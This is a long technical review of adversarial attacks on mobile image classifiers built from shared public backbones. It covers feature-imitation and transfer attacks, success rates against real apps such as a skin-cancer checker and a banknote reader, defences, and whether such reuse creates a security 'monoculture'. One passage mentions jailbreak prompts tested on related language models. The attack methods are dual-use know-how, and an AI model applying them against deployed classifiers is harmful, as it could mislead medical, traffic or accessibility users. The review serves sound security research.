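We can write a derivative model as f(x) = h(g(x)), where x is the image, g is the backbone and h is the set of new final layers. In the flower app, g outputs MobileNetV2's 1,280 features and h is the developer's own layer with five outputs.

If the developer trained only the final layers, h, anyone who downloads MobileNetV2 has an exact copy of g, the part that computes the features. An attacker can search for a small change δ that makes g(x + δ) very different from g(x), without knowing h. Because h receives only the features, it can't recover the original photo. However, a large shift in the features doesn't always change the model's answer.

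### When a shift in the features changes the answer

Suppose a backbone outputs only two features, a and b, and a photo of a fresh daisy gives (2, 1). An attacker finds a change to the photo that moves the features to (1, 2). Three apps use this backbone, each to choose between two answers. Each app has its own linear head, which computes a score by multiplying the features by fixed weights and adding the results, sometimes with a constant. A positive score means the app's first answer, and a negative score means its second.

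| App | Score | Original photo (2, 1) | Altered photo (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: daisy or tulip | a − b | 1, daisy | −1, tulip |
| B: plant or not a plant | a + b − 2 | 1, plant | 1, plant |
| C: fresh or wilted | 3a − b | 5, fresh | 1, fresh |

The same altered photo fools app A but not the other two. If w is the list of a head's weights, the score changes by

w · (g(x + δ) − g(x))

In this example, the features moved by (−1, +1). App B gives both features the same weight, so the two movements cancel and no shift in this direction would change its score. App C's score falls by 4, more than app A's, but it started at 5, so it is still positive. If the attacker could move the features twice as far, to (0, 3), app C's score would be −3 and the app would label the fresh daisy wilted.

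Most changes to the features have little effect on a real head's answer. The flower app picks the highest of five scores, so its answer depends on only four independent combinations of the 1,280 features. If an attacker pushes the features in a random direction, most of the change will not affect the answer. The attacker needs a direction that does affect it, but nobody outside the companies has seen the heads.

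### Imitating the features of another image

One solution is to copy the features of a real image. If the attacker alters the daisy photo until g(x + δ) equals g(t), where t is a photo of a tulip, then h(g(x + δ)) = h(g(t)) for every possible h. Any app that recognises the tulip will also call the altered daisy a tulip. App B gives daisies and tulips the same answer, so its answer would still be right. In practice the match is only approximate, because the change to the photo has to stay small.

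Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, tested this idea on four image classifiers built from public base models. For each task they kept whichever training method gave the best accuracy. They took 1,000 random pairs of images and altered the first image in each pair to imitate the features of the second, within a limit meant to keep the change invisible. The last two columns of the table show how often the attack produced the second image's label and how often it produced any wrong label.

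| Task | Base model | Layers left unchanged | Normal accuracy | Chosen wrong label | Any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise 65 faces | VGG-Face | 15 of 16 | 98.6% | 92.6% | 100% |
| Recognise 1,000 people's irises | VGG16 | 15 of 16 | 88.3% | 95.9% | 100% |
| Recognise 43 traffic signs | VGG16 | 10 of 16 | 96.2% | 43.7% | 95.4% |
| Recognise 102 kinds of flower | ResNet50 | None | 95.6% | 1.1% | 37.3% |

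The attack worked best where the developer had trained only the final layer. But the tasks also differ in their base models and in how much change the researchers allowed, so the number of unchanged layers can't explain every difference in the results. The iris classifier misclassified images with almost any noise added, so its 100% in the last column is weak evidence of an inherited fault.

Wang and colleagues built conventional adversarial examples that made each base model choose a wrong label from its own categories, but fewer than 0.3% of them fooled the derivatives. They explain that the derivative has a different final layer, so an image that just crosses a boundary between two of the base model's categories needn't cross any boundary in the new task. An image that makes MobileNetV2 mistake a daisy for a syringe may therefore have no effect on the flower app. An attacker is much more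 likely to succeed by targeting the features.

The team also built models by following public tutorials. Google's tutorial at the time used the base model InceptionV3 and trained only a new final layer to recognise five kinds of flower. The attack produced the chosen wrong flower 96.5% of the time. A tutorial for PyTorch, a software library from Facebook, showed how to build a classifier for ants and bees. The attack succeeded 88.0% of the time when the team trained only the final layer and 87.4% when it retrained every layer.

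The second PyTorch result looks inconsistent with the 1.1% for flowers, where the developer had also retrained every layer. Wang's team suggests that the PyTorch training hardly changed the weights because it was short and made very small adjustments. Having only two classes also makes the attack easier, because any misclassification produces the class the attacker wants. We can't predict whether an attack will fail just from knowing that a developer retrained the whole network, because the outcome depends on how much the backbone's behaviour changed.

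An unchanged backbone can reveal which base model an app uses. With a linear head, the scores are W × g(x) + B, where g(x) is the backbone's features for image x, W is a table of weights and B is a list of constants. An image designed to make all of one base model's features zero leaves only B, which makes the scores unusually similar across classes. Such images distinguished seven base models, including a MobileNet, when the researchers had trained only the final layer. The method did not work on the traffic sign and flower classifiers.

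### Attacks that need no example of the target

To get an image classified as a tulip, the attacker must have a photo of a tulip. *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* (Rezaei and Liu, 2019) looked at a harder case, in which the attacker wants a face recognition system to accept an image as one of its users but has no pictures of any of them. The system used VGG-Face with a new final layer.

One attack produces an image that makes one of the backbone's 4,096 features very large and the rest zero or nearly so. Each person's score is then roughly that feature times a single weight, so the system picks the person with the largest weight. Making the feature larger widens the gap between the scores, which makes the system more confident. The system matched 87.8% of the images to someone with over 99% confidence when it had five people to choose from, and 79.2% when it had 20.

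Unlike typical adversarial examples, these images aren't normal photos with small changes. Rezaei and Liu aimed for a feature value of 1,000, while the largest feature of a normal face averaged about 24 and never exceeded 48. When they limited the value to 200, the success rate fell to 0.27%. Their experiment shows that a shared backbone can be enough for an attacker to fool an unknown head. But a system that checked for abnormally large features would reject the images, along with some genuine faces if the limit were too strict.

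### Disturbing the layers that change least

Fine-tuning usually changes a network's general-purpose early layers less than its later ones. Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, confirmed this pattern in three networks and designed an attack that exploits it.

The attack creates one fixed pattern that the attacker can add to any photo, changing no pixel by more than 5% of the full brightness range. The pattern makes the output of the first layer as large as possible, which hides the details that later layers need. The researchers built it using only the base model and its original training images. They then fine-tuned the base models for ten other tasks, such as recognising cars, pets, food and birds, and added the pattern to the test photos.

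The fine-tuned models gave wrong answers for 72% to 95% of the altered photos on average, depending on the base model. These rates include mistakes the models would have made anyway. When every pixel was shifted by the same 5%, with no pattern, the models gave about 13% wrong answers, so most of the errors come from the attack.

The results behind these averages differ widely between tasks. With ResNet101, the car classifier got 94% of the altered photos wrong, but the house number classifier got only 11% wrong. Two derivatives of one base model can react very differently to the same kind of disturbance, like apps A and B in the example.

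We can't predict how well an attack will work against a base model's derivatives from how well it works against the base model itself. On ResNet101, an older attack aimed at the network's answers caused errors in 88% of the base model's own test photos but only 44% on average in the ten new tasks. The basic version of Ban and Dong's attack caused errors in only 37% of the base model's test photos but 67% on average in the new tasks.

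Wang's team had found that early layers were a bad target. When their attack imitated layer 10 or an earlier layer of the face network, it produced the chosen wrong label at most 1.2% of the time. This is compatible with Ban and Dong's result because the two attacks had different goals. Imitating an early layer means giving a photo of one person the edges and textures of another person's photo, which is hard to do without visibly changing the first photo. Ban and Dong only needed to disrupt the early layers, and they counted any wrong answer as a success.

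The best layer to disturb also depends on how the base model was trained. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) studied vision transformers, which are image networks that process a picture as a set of small patches. Older ones trained on labelled images were weakest in their middle and late layers, while newer ones trained without labels were weakest in their early layers. The study also compared each layer's outputs before and after fine-tuning and found that they changed less for adversarial images than for normal ones. Fine-tuning had therefore changed the weakness less than it had changed how the models handled normal images.

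### Recent tests with public backbones

*Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more precise version of these attacks. It trains a second network to alter photos so that a public backbone gives every altered photo the features of one image chosen by the attacker. The paper tests this on ten backbones with the same architecture, each trained by a different method on CIFAR10, a collection of tiny photos of animals and vehicles.

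With the backbone unchanged, the attack's success depended on how closely the attacker's training photos resembled those in the new task. When the attacker used CIFAR10 photos and the derivative classified photos from another animal collection, the derivative gave the chosen answer 61% of the time on average, with rates from 21% to 98% across the ten backbones. The average was 98% when the attacker also used photos from the animal collection.

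The team then fine-tuned six of the backbones along with their new final layers. The attack still produced the chosen answer in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the backbone, compared with 1.1% for the fully retrained flower classifier in 2018. Lei and colleagues attribute the result to the backbone's weights changing very little. The new task was also close to the original one, since the fine-tuning photos came from a collection whose categories largely overlap with CIFAR10's. A developer who adapts a general photo classifier to skin cancer is likely to change the backbone more.

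Some attacks also worked between backbones that had no weights in common. Photos altered using one of four backbones made the others give the attacker's chosen answer 56% to 81% of the time on average, although the rate was below 5% for some pairs and above 99% for others. All the backbones had the same architecture and training photos. A MobileNet that a company trains from scratch on similar data may therefore share some of the public version's weaknesses, even though it isn't a derivative.

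Knowing the task helps the attacker. *SW-ProxyCE* (Cong, Liu and Wu, 2026) studied models that interpret electrical signals from the brain. It assumed the attacker has the public backbone and a few labelled recordings for the same task, but can't use the private model. The attacker averages the features for each class, then moves a recording's features away from the average for its correct class and towards the others. In the two-feature example, the average features of daisies and tulips would show that app A depends on the difference between a and b.

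This approach consistently worked better than pushing the features away from their original values, both with an unchanged backbone and after full fine-tuning. A mobile app's task is usually obvious from its app store description, so an attacker could often collect suitable examples.

### What weakens the link

Retraining turns the public backbone g into a private version, g′. The attack still works if δ moves the features of g′ much as it moves those of g. *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (2019), a survey by Rezaei and Liu, concludes that the most effective protection is to make the backbone considerably different from the public one.

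Wang's team tested this directly by retraining the face classifier with the requirement that its features differ from the base model's by at least a set amount. The attack then made the classifier report a chosen face 30.9% of the time, down from 92.6%, while normal accuracy fell from 98.6% to 95.7%. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between faces and flowers, because the task and the base model stayed the same. However, the attack still caused some kind of mistake 91.5% of the time, and the extra training took two hours instead of a few minutes.

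A weakness is less likely to carry over when the new task is far from the original one, mainly because the developer has to retrain more of the model. The traffic sign classifier was only 62.5% accurate with just a new final layer, compared with 96.2% when the developer also retrained five more layers. For faces, the base model already did nearly the same job, and training only the final layer gave the best accuracy. The five-flower app is closer to the face case because it already works well with an unchanged backbone, so its developer has little reason to retrain more layers, though doing so would also make the app safer.

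Developers with few photos may have to train only the final layer. When Wang's team cut the training data for the face classifier from 90 to 50 photos per person, training only the final layer still gave 97.7% accuracy, but retraining two additional layers reduced it to 19.1%.

Quantisation also changes the backbone, but usually only slightly. In the example, app A gives the altered daisy a score of −1. If rounding the weights shifts each feature by at most 0.1, the score changes by at most 0.2 and the app still labels the photo a tulip. An altered photo that scored only −0.1 might be labelled a daisy again. The attacks that quantisation stops should therefore mostly be those that only just work. This is an inference from the mechanism, since the laboratory results above don't isolate the effect of quantisation.

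The app's image processing can weaken an attack more. Suppose the attacker makes one pixel eight levels brighter and its neighbour eight levels darker. If the app shrinks the photo by averaging neighbouring pixels, the changes cancel. Cropping can remove part of the attack's pattern or move the rest to a different position in the network's input. Ban and Dong used photos already cut to 224 by 224 pixels, so their results don't show how well the pattern survives when an app resizes the altered photo.

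The closest measurement comes from a defence that Wang's team tried, which removes random pixels from each photo, classifies three such versions and takes the majority answer. With about 40% of the pixels removed, the attack got the photo classified as the chosen face 30.3% of the time instead of 92.6%, and normal accuracy fell to 91.4%. But the model still misclassified 92.5% of the attack photos. An attacker who expects the processing can also allow for it when preparing the photo, and an app's resizing is easier to predict than random pixel removal.

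### Whether resistance carries over too

A backbone can also pass on resistance to attacks. For a linear head, the score can change by at most the length of w times the distance the features move. App A's weights are (1, −1), with a length of about 1.41. If no small change to a photo could move the features by more than 0.5, the score could change by at most 0.71, and the app would still label the photo with a score of 1 as a daisy. A small change might still make it label a daisy photo with a score of 0.3 as a tulip.

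*How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness (almost) without Touching the Pre-Trained Foundation* (2025) also found a close theoretical link between stable features and resistance to adversarial attacks in the final task. Its method trains a separate network to clean up the input before it reaches the unmodified base model.

Developers usually make a network resistant to adversarial examples through adversarial training, which adds such examples, correctly labeled, to the training data. *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) found that retraining only the early layers this way made a network much more resistant, while retraining only the late layers did not. A developer who follows the usual tutorial and trains only the final layer is therefore unlikely to repair a weak backbone.

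A resistant base model helps less than one might expect if the developer fine-tunes it in the ordinary way. Ban and Dong tested four combinations, all using ResNet50. The table gives the average share of wrong answers across the ten tasks when they added their pattern.

| Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.8% | 30.0% |
| Adversarially trained | 68.9% | 31.6% |

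The resistant base model reduced errors by only nine percentage points after ordinary fine-tuning. Adversarial fine-tuning reduced them by 48 points even with an ordinary base model, and using a resistant one didn't reduce them further. Error rates in the right-hand column were also near 30% under much weaker attacks, so many of those errors are probably ordinary mistakes. Each experiment ran only once, so the difference between 30.0% and 31.6% is meaningless, but this doesn't undermine the main result.

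These figures are for models whose developers retrained the backbone. The calculation for app A assumes an unchanged backbone, so the figures don't contradict it.

Longer fine-tuning can make a model less resistant to altered photos, even when the base model had no special training. In one of Ban and Dong's tests, a model classified 55% of the altered photos correctly after five passes through the training data, but only 29% after 19 passes. Its accuracy on normal photos rose by 1.6 points over the same period.

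Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a much larger experiment, described in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned a vision transformer with seven methods, producing 231 models, and attacked each model directly at many points during training. On a collection of photos in 256 categories, the share of attacked photos that the models classified correctly rose to about 25% early on, then fell to about 10%, by which time accuracy on unaltered photos had reached about 90%. They suggest that a model first benefits from the general features of its base and later picks up subtle patterns in the new photos, which improve accuracy but are easy for an attacker to disturb.

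Their attacker had full access to the fine-tuned model, so the experiment doesn't measure transfer from the public base. Long fine-tuning may make a model harder to attack through the base model and easier to attack directly. But the first effect isn't guaranteed. Ban and Dong's pattern came from the base model and became more effective as training continued.

Adversarial fine-tuning usually lowers accuracy on normal inputs. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) cites an earlier method that raised accuracy on attacked photos from 36% to 62% but lowered it on normal photos from 82% to 69%. Few developers of a plant-identification app would accept that loss to prevent an attack they have never seen.

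The paper's own defence combines two adversarially fine-tuned public backbones with a third that learns only from the developer's normal photos, and relies on whichever part is more confident. On average, accuracy on normal photos stayed about the same or improved, depending on the task. But the app has to run three backbones instead of one, which is a heavy burden on a phone when the developer chose MobileNet to save computation.

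## How often attacks carried over in tests on app models

Several teams have tested attacks on models from real apps. When they prepared the altered images using only a public base model, the app models got about a quarter to a third of them wrong. Attacks adapted to each app succeeded much more often. Nobody seems to have tested whether the same altered image fools many apps built on the same base model.

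### Ten models based on MobileNet

Huang and colleagues published the first of these tests in 2021. They chose ten of the 43 derivatives they had found in Android apps, all based on MobileNetV1 or V2. For each model they collected ten suitable photos from the internet, such as photos of ten kinds of plant for QQ Browser's plant identifier. They altered the photos with 11 standard attack methods, using only the most similar public model, and then gave the altered photos to the app's model. Two researchers inspected the altered photos, and any that looked modified counted as a failed attack. For comparison, they repeated the test with a randomly chosen public model.

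The attack success rate averaged 23% with the matching base and 7% with a random one.

| App | What the model recognises | Similarity to base | Success with matching base | Success with random base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palm Doctor | Skin cancers | 98.5% | 57% | 31% |
| My Pokemon | Pokémon | 96.7% | 45% | 20% |
| Bei Ke | Scenes | 81.3% | 28% | 2% |
| QQ Browser | Plants | 75.0% | 27% | 15% |
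| Image Checker | ImageNet categories | 48.0% | 26% | 0% |
| Taobao | Products | 47.0% | 12% | 0% |
| Baidu Image | Flowers | 46.6% | 10% | 0% |
| iQIYI | Actors | 45.6% | 8% | 0% |
| Tencent Map | Traffic conditions | 45.0% | 7% | 0% |
| Fresh Fruits | Whether fruit has gone bad | 29.8% | 4% | 0% |

Knowing the base clearly helped. The matching base did at least as well as the random one in 109 of the 110 combinations of model and method. The team says it successfully attacked all ten apps, but its standard for success was low, since it counted Fresh Fruits, where 4 of 110 attempts succeeded.

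The averages also combine strong and weak methods, with success rates ranging from 8% to 40%. An attacker with a copy of the app could try all 11 methods and keep the one that works best. Choosing the best method for each model raises the average to 50% with the matching base and 9% with a random one. These figures are somewhat too high because the best method was chosen and scored on the same ten photos.

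Huang's team calculated a correlation of 0.93 between a model's similarity to its base and the success of the attack, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. This figure is based on ten models, and it falls to 0.84 without the two models most similar to their bases, which come from Palm Doctor and My Pokemon.

The results for those two models probably also include errors that the attacks didn't cause. With a random base, My Pokemon's model misclassified exactly two photos in ten under all 11 methods, and Palm Doctor's misclassified three in ten under ten of them. The researchers don't mention checking whether the models classified the original photos correctly.

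If we subtract each model's random-base rate to allow for such mistakes, Palm Doctor's result falls to 26 percentage points and My Pokemon's to 25, about the same as Bei Ke's and Image Checker's. The correlation drops to 0.77. Models that are closer to their base still seem easier to attack, but we can't tell how strong the relationship is from ten models with different tasks, categories and photos.

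Image Checker's model seems from its file name to be an unmodified MobileNetV1. An attack prepared on the same network should succeed nearly every time, but this one succeeded only 26% of the time. A mismatch between the app's model and the public copy may explain both this result and the model's low similarity score.

### Adapting the attack to each app

In 2022, Huang and Chen tested how much an attacker gains by studying the target model. They built their own derivatives for most of these experiments, so they knew which base each one had and how much of it had changed. In each test they altered 50 photos from a single category, such as bougainvillea. The derivative had classified all 50 correctly before the change, so its ordinary mistakes don't inflate the results.

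They compared three attacks. The first used only the public base, as in 2021. The second used a substitute they trained from the same base, imitating how the developer had adapted it. The substitute learned to tell the chosen category from one other. In the third attack, that other category was the one the target most often confused with the chosen category. The table shows the results for derivatives with an unchanged backbone.

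| Derivative's task | Base model | Base alone | Substitute | Substitute with most confusable category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 102 kinds of flower | MobileNetV2 | 14% | 36% | 44% |
| 102 kinds of flower | InceptionV3 | 4% | 12% | 22% |
| 102 kinds of flower | ResNet50V2 | 6% | 14% | 20% |
| 43 traffic signs | MobileNetV2 | 34% | 72% | 78% |
| 10 kinds of object | MobileNetV2 | 6% | 14% | 24% |

In every row, the substitute succeeded at least twice as often as the base alone. Small differences between rows mean little, because each result comes from 50 photos of one category. Huang and Chen report four separate experiments with the same settings on the flower classifier based on MobileNetV2. The base alone succeeded on 14% of the photos in three of them and 22% in the fourth.

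Retraining the backbone did not protect the flower classifier against the substitute. An attacker who can see how a developer adapted the model can copy those changes too. Attacks using the substitute succeeded 36% of the time when the backbone was unchanged and 50% to 58% of the time when the developer had retrained 10 to 60 layers. With 30 layers retrained, attacks using the base model alone succeeded on only 12% of photos.

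These results weaken the idea that one attack on MobileNet would work on every app whose model is derived from it. For the more successful attacks, the attacker needs the model file, a list of its categories, suitable photos and a new substitute model for each app. Each substitute targets only one category, so disguising both tulips and roses requires two. The shared base reduces the work because the attacker doesn't have to train each substitute from scratch, and Huang and Chen automated part of the process.

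The low success rates for the base model alone may understate the risk, because these attacks targeted its outputs. In laboratory tests by Wang's team, attacks on the backbone's features carried over far better.

*Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) found that attacks using only the pretrained backbone were nearly as effective as attacks with full access to the model adapted from it. This held across different datasets and ways of adapting the backbone. Neither of the two Huang studies tried such an attack on app models, so we don't know whether it would work as well on them.

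### What the count of fooled apps means

In their best-known result, Huang and Chen successfully attacked 38 (71.7%) of the 53 apps in which they had found fine-tuned models. They counted an attack as successful if altered images of a chosen category fooled the app and people didn't notice the changes. They don't give a minimum share of images that had to fool the app, so an app that made occasional mistakes could count the same as one that nearly always failed.

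The true share of vulnerable apps could be higher than 71.7%, because the other 15 apps weren't necessarily more secure. Some had no label file, so the team couldn't choose a category to attack. Others performed rare tasks, such as recognising prostate cancer, for which the team couldn't find enough images to train a good substitute model.

It is also unclear what counted as a successful attack for many of the 53 apps. The models in 26 of them classify whole images, while those in the other 27 locate objects, outline them or find parts of a person's body. An attack on one of those 27 might make the model miss an object or draw the outline in the wrong place, but Huang and Chen don't explain how large an error had to be.

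The percentage also leaves out most of the apps. The 38 apps are 9.6% of the 394 with TensorFlow Lite models and 0.06% of all 63,112 collected.

Huang and Chen give image-level results for three of the apps, using the most confusable category each time:

- A skin cancer app misclassified 47 of 50 altered images (94%). In one example, it reported healthy skin for a photo of a melanoma.
- A traffic sign app misclassified 38 of 50 (76%). It took a stop sign for a speed limit.
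- An app that reads banknotes aloud to blind people misclassified 28 of 50 (56%). It took a 500-rupee note for a 2,000-rupee one.

The traffic sign app had an unchanged backbone, while the developer of the skin cancer app had retrained the whole backbone. This retraining didn't stop an attack adapted to the app. These apps were chosen to show what could go wrong, so their average isn't an estimate for apps in general.

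Huang and Chen also report how much better their attack did on these apps than the 2021 attack. For the traffic sign and banknote apps, the improvements they report match a comparison with 23%, the average for the ten models in the earlier study. They probably didn't run the older attack on these two apps, so we can't tell from the comparison how many of the images would have worked without a substitute.

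An attack that succeeds in a test may still be hard to use against a real person. In the 2026 survey *SoK*, Huang and colleagues call it a strong assumption that the attacker controls the input, because users normally take or choose the photos themselves. To attack an app that checks moles, for example, someone would have to alter the user's photo before the app processed it. An attacker could alter a traffic sign directly, but the change would have to work from different distances and in different light, and the success rates above are only for altered image files.

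### iPhone models and their Android versions

Hu and colleagues attacked ten Core ML models from nine of the iPhone apps they had collected by September 2022. They built the adversarial examples on the Android version of each model, whose weights they could read. The introduction to their paper gives an average success rate of 75% on the iPhone models, but the results table gives 70%. The rate on the Android versions was 72%.

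Converting a model to Apple's format therefore did little to protect it. Updating the model may not help much either. In Merlin Bird ID, the attack succeeded 78% of the time against version 17 of the model on Android and 76% of the time against version 18 on the iPhone.

These rates measure transfer between two versions of one company's model, so they are weak evidence about unrelated apps. The comparison Hu's team ran with the 2021 method gives a more useful figure. Using only the closest public model, the team fooled the eight iPhone models that had a public match 34% of the time on average.

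The eight results ranged from 28% to 39%, whereas the 2021 results ranged from 4% to 57%. Hu's team also checked beforehand that the apps recognised the original photos. The average was higher partly because the team allowed larger changes to the photos for several methods. For one method with the same limit on changes in both studies, the success rate was 34%, compared with 27% in 2021.

### A stricter test on more models

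Deng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Real-world Threats to Deep Learning Models in Android Apps*, tested many more models. They collected 62,583 apps from Google Play and other Android stores between May 2020 and October 2021 and found 960 models in 568 of them. Of these models, 245 were distinct, including 84 MobileNets.

The team considered a model defeated if a single attack method worked on at least 80% of the test photos, with 50 photos for each category. By this standard, they defeated 116 of the 245 models (47%). They attacked only image models but seem to have included audio and text models in the total, so the share of image models defeated may be higher. In the 2021 test of ten models, Palm Doctor's was the only one on which any method worked at least 80% of the time.

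Most of these successes don't depend on a shared base. One method that calculates changes directly on the app's own model defeated 86 of the 116. Transfer attacks were much less successful. Deng and colleagues tried them on 68 models, most of them encrypted or in private formats, and defeated 12 (18%). They trained a substitute on each model's outputs, with no limit on the number of queries, so even these 12 successes required separate work on each app.

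The researchers also made quantised versions of 20 app models and attacked both versions of each directly. With small changes to the photos, the success rate was 5 to 10 percentage points lower on the quantised versions. Adversarial examples built on the original versions also transferred poorly to the quantised ones. An attack using a substitute model needed 32,500 queries to do as much damage to a quantised model as it did to an unquantised one after 13,333.

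This may help explain the low rates for attacks that use only the base, since attackers usually prepare their examples on an unquantised public model. Of the 587 models Deng's team could inspect, 41% were quantised. In the 2021 study, three of the ten models have "quant" or "8bit" in their file names. One of the three is Image Checker's model, so rounding may partly explain why the attack on it did so badly.

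An app's own image processing can also stop some attacks, and many apps and messaging services already compress photos. In tests on another 20 models, Deng's team tried JPEG compression and a method that moves pixels around, and the attack success rate fell by an average of 17%.

Later studies have also reported high success rates, but again by attacking each app separately. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review, describes one in which attacks using substitute models trained on the apps' outputs succeeded 66.6% of the time on average across ten apps. It also cites a testing tool that found potential weaknesses in 47% of the commercial apps examined.

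In *Beyond the Model*, Sang, Huang and colleagues (2023) attacked apps through code the apps had in common. They changed how the apps prepare images for Google's ML Kit, for instance by altering the rotation. They inserted the change into 261 of 320 apps (82%) and tested a random selection, most of which stopped working properly. A victim would have to install the modified app. The attack didn't change the models, so it doesn't show that the models share a weakness.

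### The missing test of joint failure

The published success rates are for one model at a time, so we can't use them to work out how often several apps would fail together. Suppose ten apps each get 23% of the same set of altered photos wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten get a given photo wrong is 0.23 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 2.4 million. If they all fail on the same photos, the chance is 23%.

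Some of the teams already had apps suitable for testing the same photo on more than one model. The 2021 sample included a plant identifier from QQ Browser and a flower identifier from Baidu Image, both based on MobileNet. Huang's team collected separate photos for each model, so it didn't find out whether a flower photo that fooled one would also fool the other. Three of the apps in Hu's test can identify birds, but that team reported the results for each model separately.

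Deng's team came closest to showing a joint failure among real apps. It found the same model file, nsfw.pb, in 19 social and video apps, including HOLLA, which had over 10 million installs. The model decides whether an image is suitable for work, and the researchers altered a photo of a dog so that the model labelled it unsuitable. They don't report trying that photo on the other apps. Identical models give the same answer to the same input, so it could well have worked on all 19, unless some of them resize or compress photos differently. Even so, that result would apply only to exact copies of a model, not to derivatives.

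No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have filled this gap. The *SoK* survey lists the main attacks on mobile models but mentions no test of joint failure. Lei and colleagues assume that an attacker wants images that work on any model with the same public backbone, but they tested such images on laboratory models. Ban and Dong's laboratory test of one fixed pattern on ten tasks is the nearest equivalent for image networks, but they reported a separate error rate for each task.

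A proper test would compare several apps whose models come from exactly the same public model file with apps that do the same job using unrelated models. The researchers would choose photos that all the apps recognise, alter them using only the public model, show every app the same altered photos, and record which apps failed on each one. If the apps built on the public model failed on the same photos more often than the other apps did, the shared model would be the likely reason. For apps that do different jobs, the researchers could add the same pattern to photos that suit each app.

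*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes testing 150 related language models with 3,211 prompts designed to get harmful answers. Only 0.4% of the prompts worked at least nine times in ten on every model. Image classifiers may behave differently, but the app studies lack a comparable count of attacks that work reliably on every related model.

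## Whether the reuse amounts to a monoculture

Apps form a monoculture if many of them share a component and a fault in it makes many of them fail together. The app surveys provide evidence about the first condition and the attack tests about the second, although the researchers had other aims. Exact copies of Google's detectors come close to meeting both conditions. Derivatives of MobileNet are much rarer, and nobody has measured whether they fail together.

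### Where the idea comes from

The term "monoculture" comes from farming. Irish farmers in the 1840s grew genetically identical potatoes, and the same rot killed them all. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) extended the comparison to software. They argued that the dominance of Microsoft's products was a security risk because an attacker who finds one flaw in a widely used system can exploit it on every computer that runs it.

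Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, looked back at that report, which he had co-written, and found three weaknesses in the argument:

- Computers with the same operating system still differ in their networks, firewalls and updates. The Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims.
- Diversity is expensive, and experts can secure one system better than less skilled staff can secure two.
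- Two operating systems add little variety compared with hundreds of kinds of potato, and they give attackers two sets of flaws to look for.

He still thought monocultures were dangerous, but he thought protecting the systems people already had was more important. A year earlier, *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) had defended automated diversity, a compromise in which everyone runs the same software but each copy automatically gets small variations.

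*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) applies the idea to automated decisions, using the term "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In its model, two firms each hire one applicant, in random order. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use a more accurate ranking available to both. If both use the common ranking, the firm that chooses second must hire the second-ranked applicant. With its own ranking, it would have had an independent chance to find someone the common ranking underrated. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two assumptions about the rankings, each firm can be better off using the common ranking whatever the other does, even though both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

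This kind of harm doesn't require an attack or an unexpected shock, but it arises because the firms compete for the same applicants, so it doesn't carry over to apps that label photos. It may not be large even in hiring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that the risk to overall welfare there does not seem grave.

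Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, studied a case closer to mobile apps. They broadened the definition of monoculture to include different systems that share components, such as training data or a base model. They hypothesized that such systems fail the same people more often than unrelated systems do.

### Measuring joint failure

To test the hypothesis, Bommasani's team compared how often all the systems fail on the same case with how often that would happen if their failures were independent:

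joint-failure ratio = share of cases in which every system fails / product of the systems' separate failure rates

Suppose a researcher shows the same 100 altered flower photos to three apps. The first app gets 20 wrong, the second 25 and the third 40. If their mistakes are independent, we would expect all three to fail on 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.02 of the photos, or 2 in 100. If 12 photos fool all three, the ratio of observed to expected joint failures is 12 / 2 = 6. A ratio of 1 means joint failures are as common as we would expect by chance, and 0 means there are none.

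The highest possible ratio in this example is 10, because the first app fails on only 20 photos. If each app got half of the photos wrong, the ratio could not exceed 4. Comparisons are therefore safest between groups of apps with similar failure rates.

The separate attack success rates in the app studies don't show this ratio. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) criticizes current robustness tests for large AI models on the same grounds and proposes a measure for a whole pool of models. It focuses mainly on distillation, in which developers train smaller models on a larger one's outputs and may pass on its weaknesses.

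A high ratio doesn't prove that the apps have a common component, because unrelated apps can fail together on photos that are hard for all of them. Suppose half of the photos are sharp and half are blurred. Three unrelated apps never fail on a sharp photo, and each fails independently on 40% of the blurred ones. Each app then fails on 20% of all photos, so if failures were independent across the whole set, all three would fail on 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of the photos. They actually all fail on half of 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 3.2%, which gives a ratio of 4.

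*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows how much this matters for language models. It reanalyses the answers of 72 models to one set of multiple-choice questions and of 451 models to another. Measured by earlier methods, the models agreed much more than their accuracy would predict. When the analysis also allowed for the difficulty of each question, this excess usually shrank sharply, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

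Adjusting for how hard each case is can also hide a real monoculture. In another experiment, Jo's team trained 57 simple models to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, which combine the answers of many decision trees. When the team compared the forests only with one another, they seemed unrelated, because any case they all got wrong looked like a hard case. Their shared mistakes showed only when the team added other types of model to the comparison.

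A test that included only MobileNet derivatives could go wrong in the same way. If the models misclassified the same photo, the researchers couldn't tell whether the models had inherited a weakness or the photo was hard to recognise.

### Do models with a common base fail together?

Bommasani's team tested this with ordinary mistakes, not adversarial examples. In one experiment, they built separate models to detect earrings and necklaces in photos of celebrities. They built each model in three ways: by feature extraction from CLIP, a public image model from OpenAI; by fine-tuning CLIP; and by training the same architecture from scratch.

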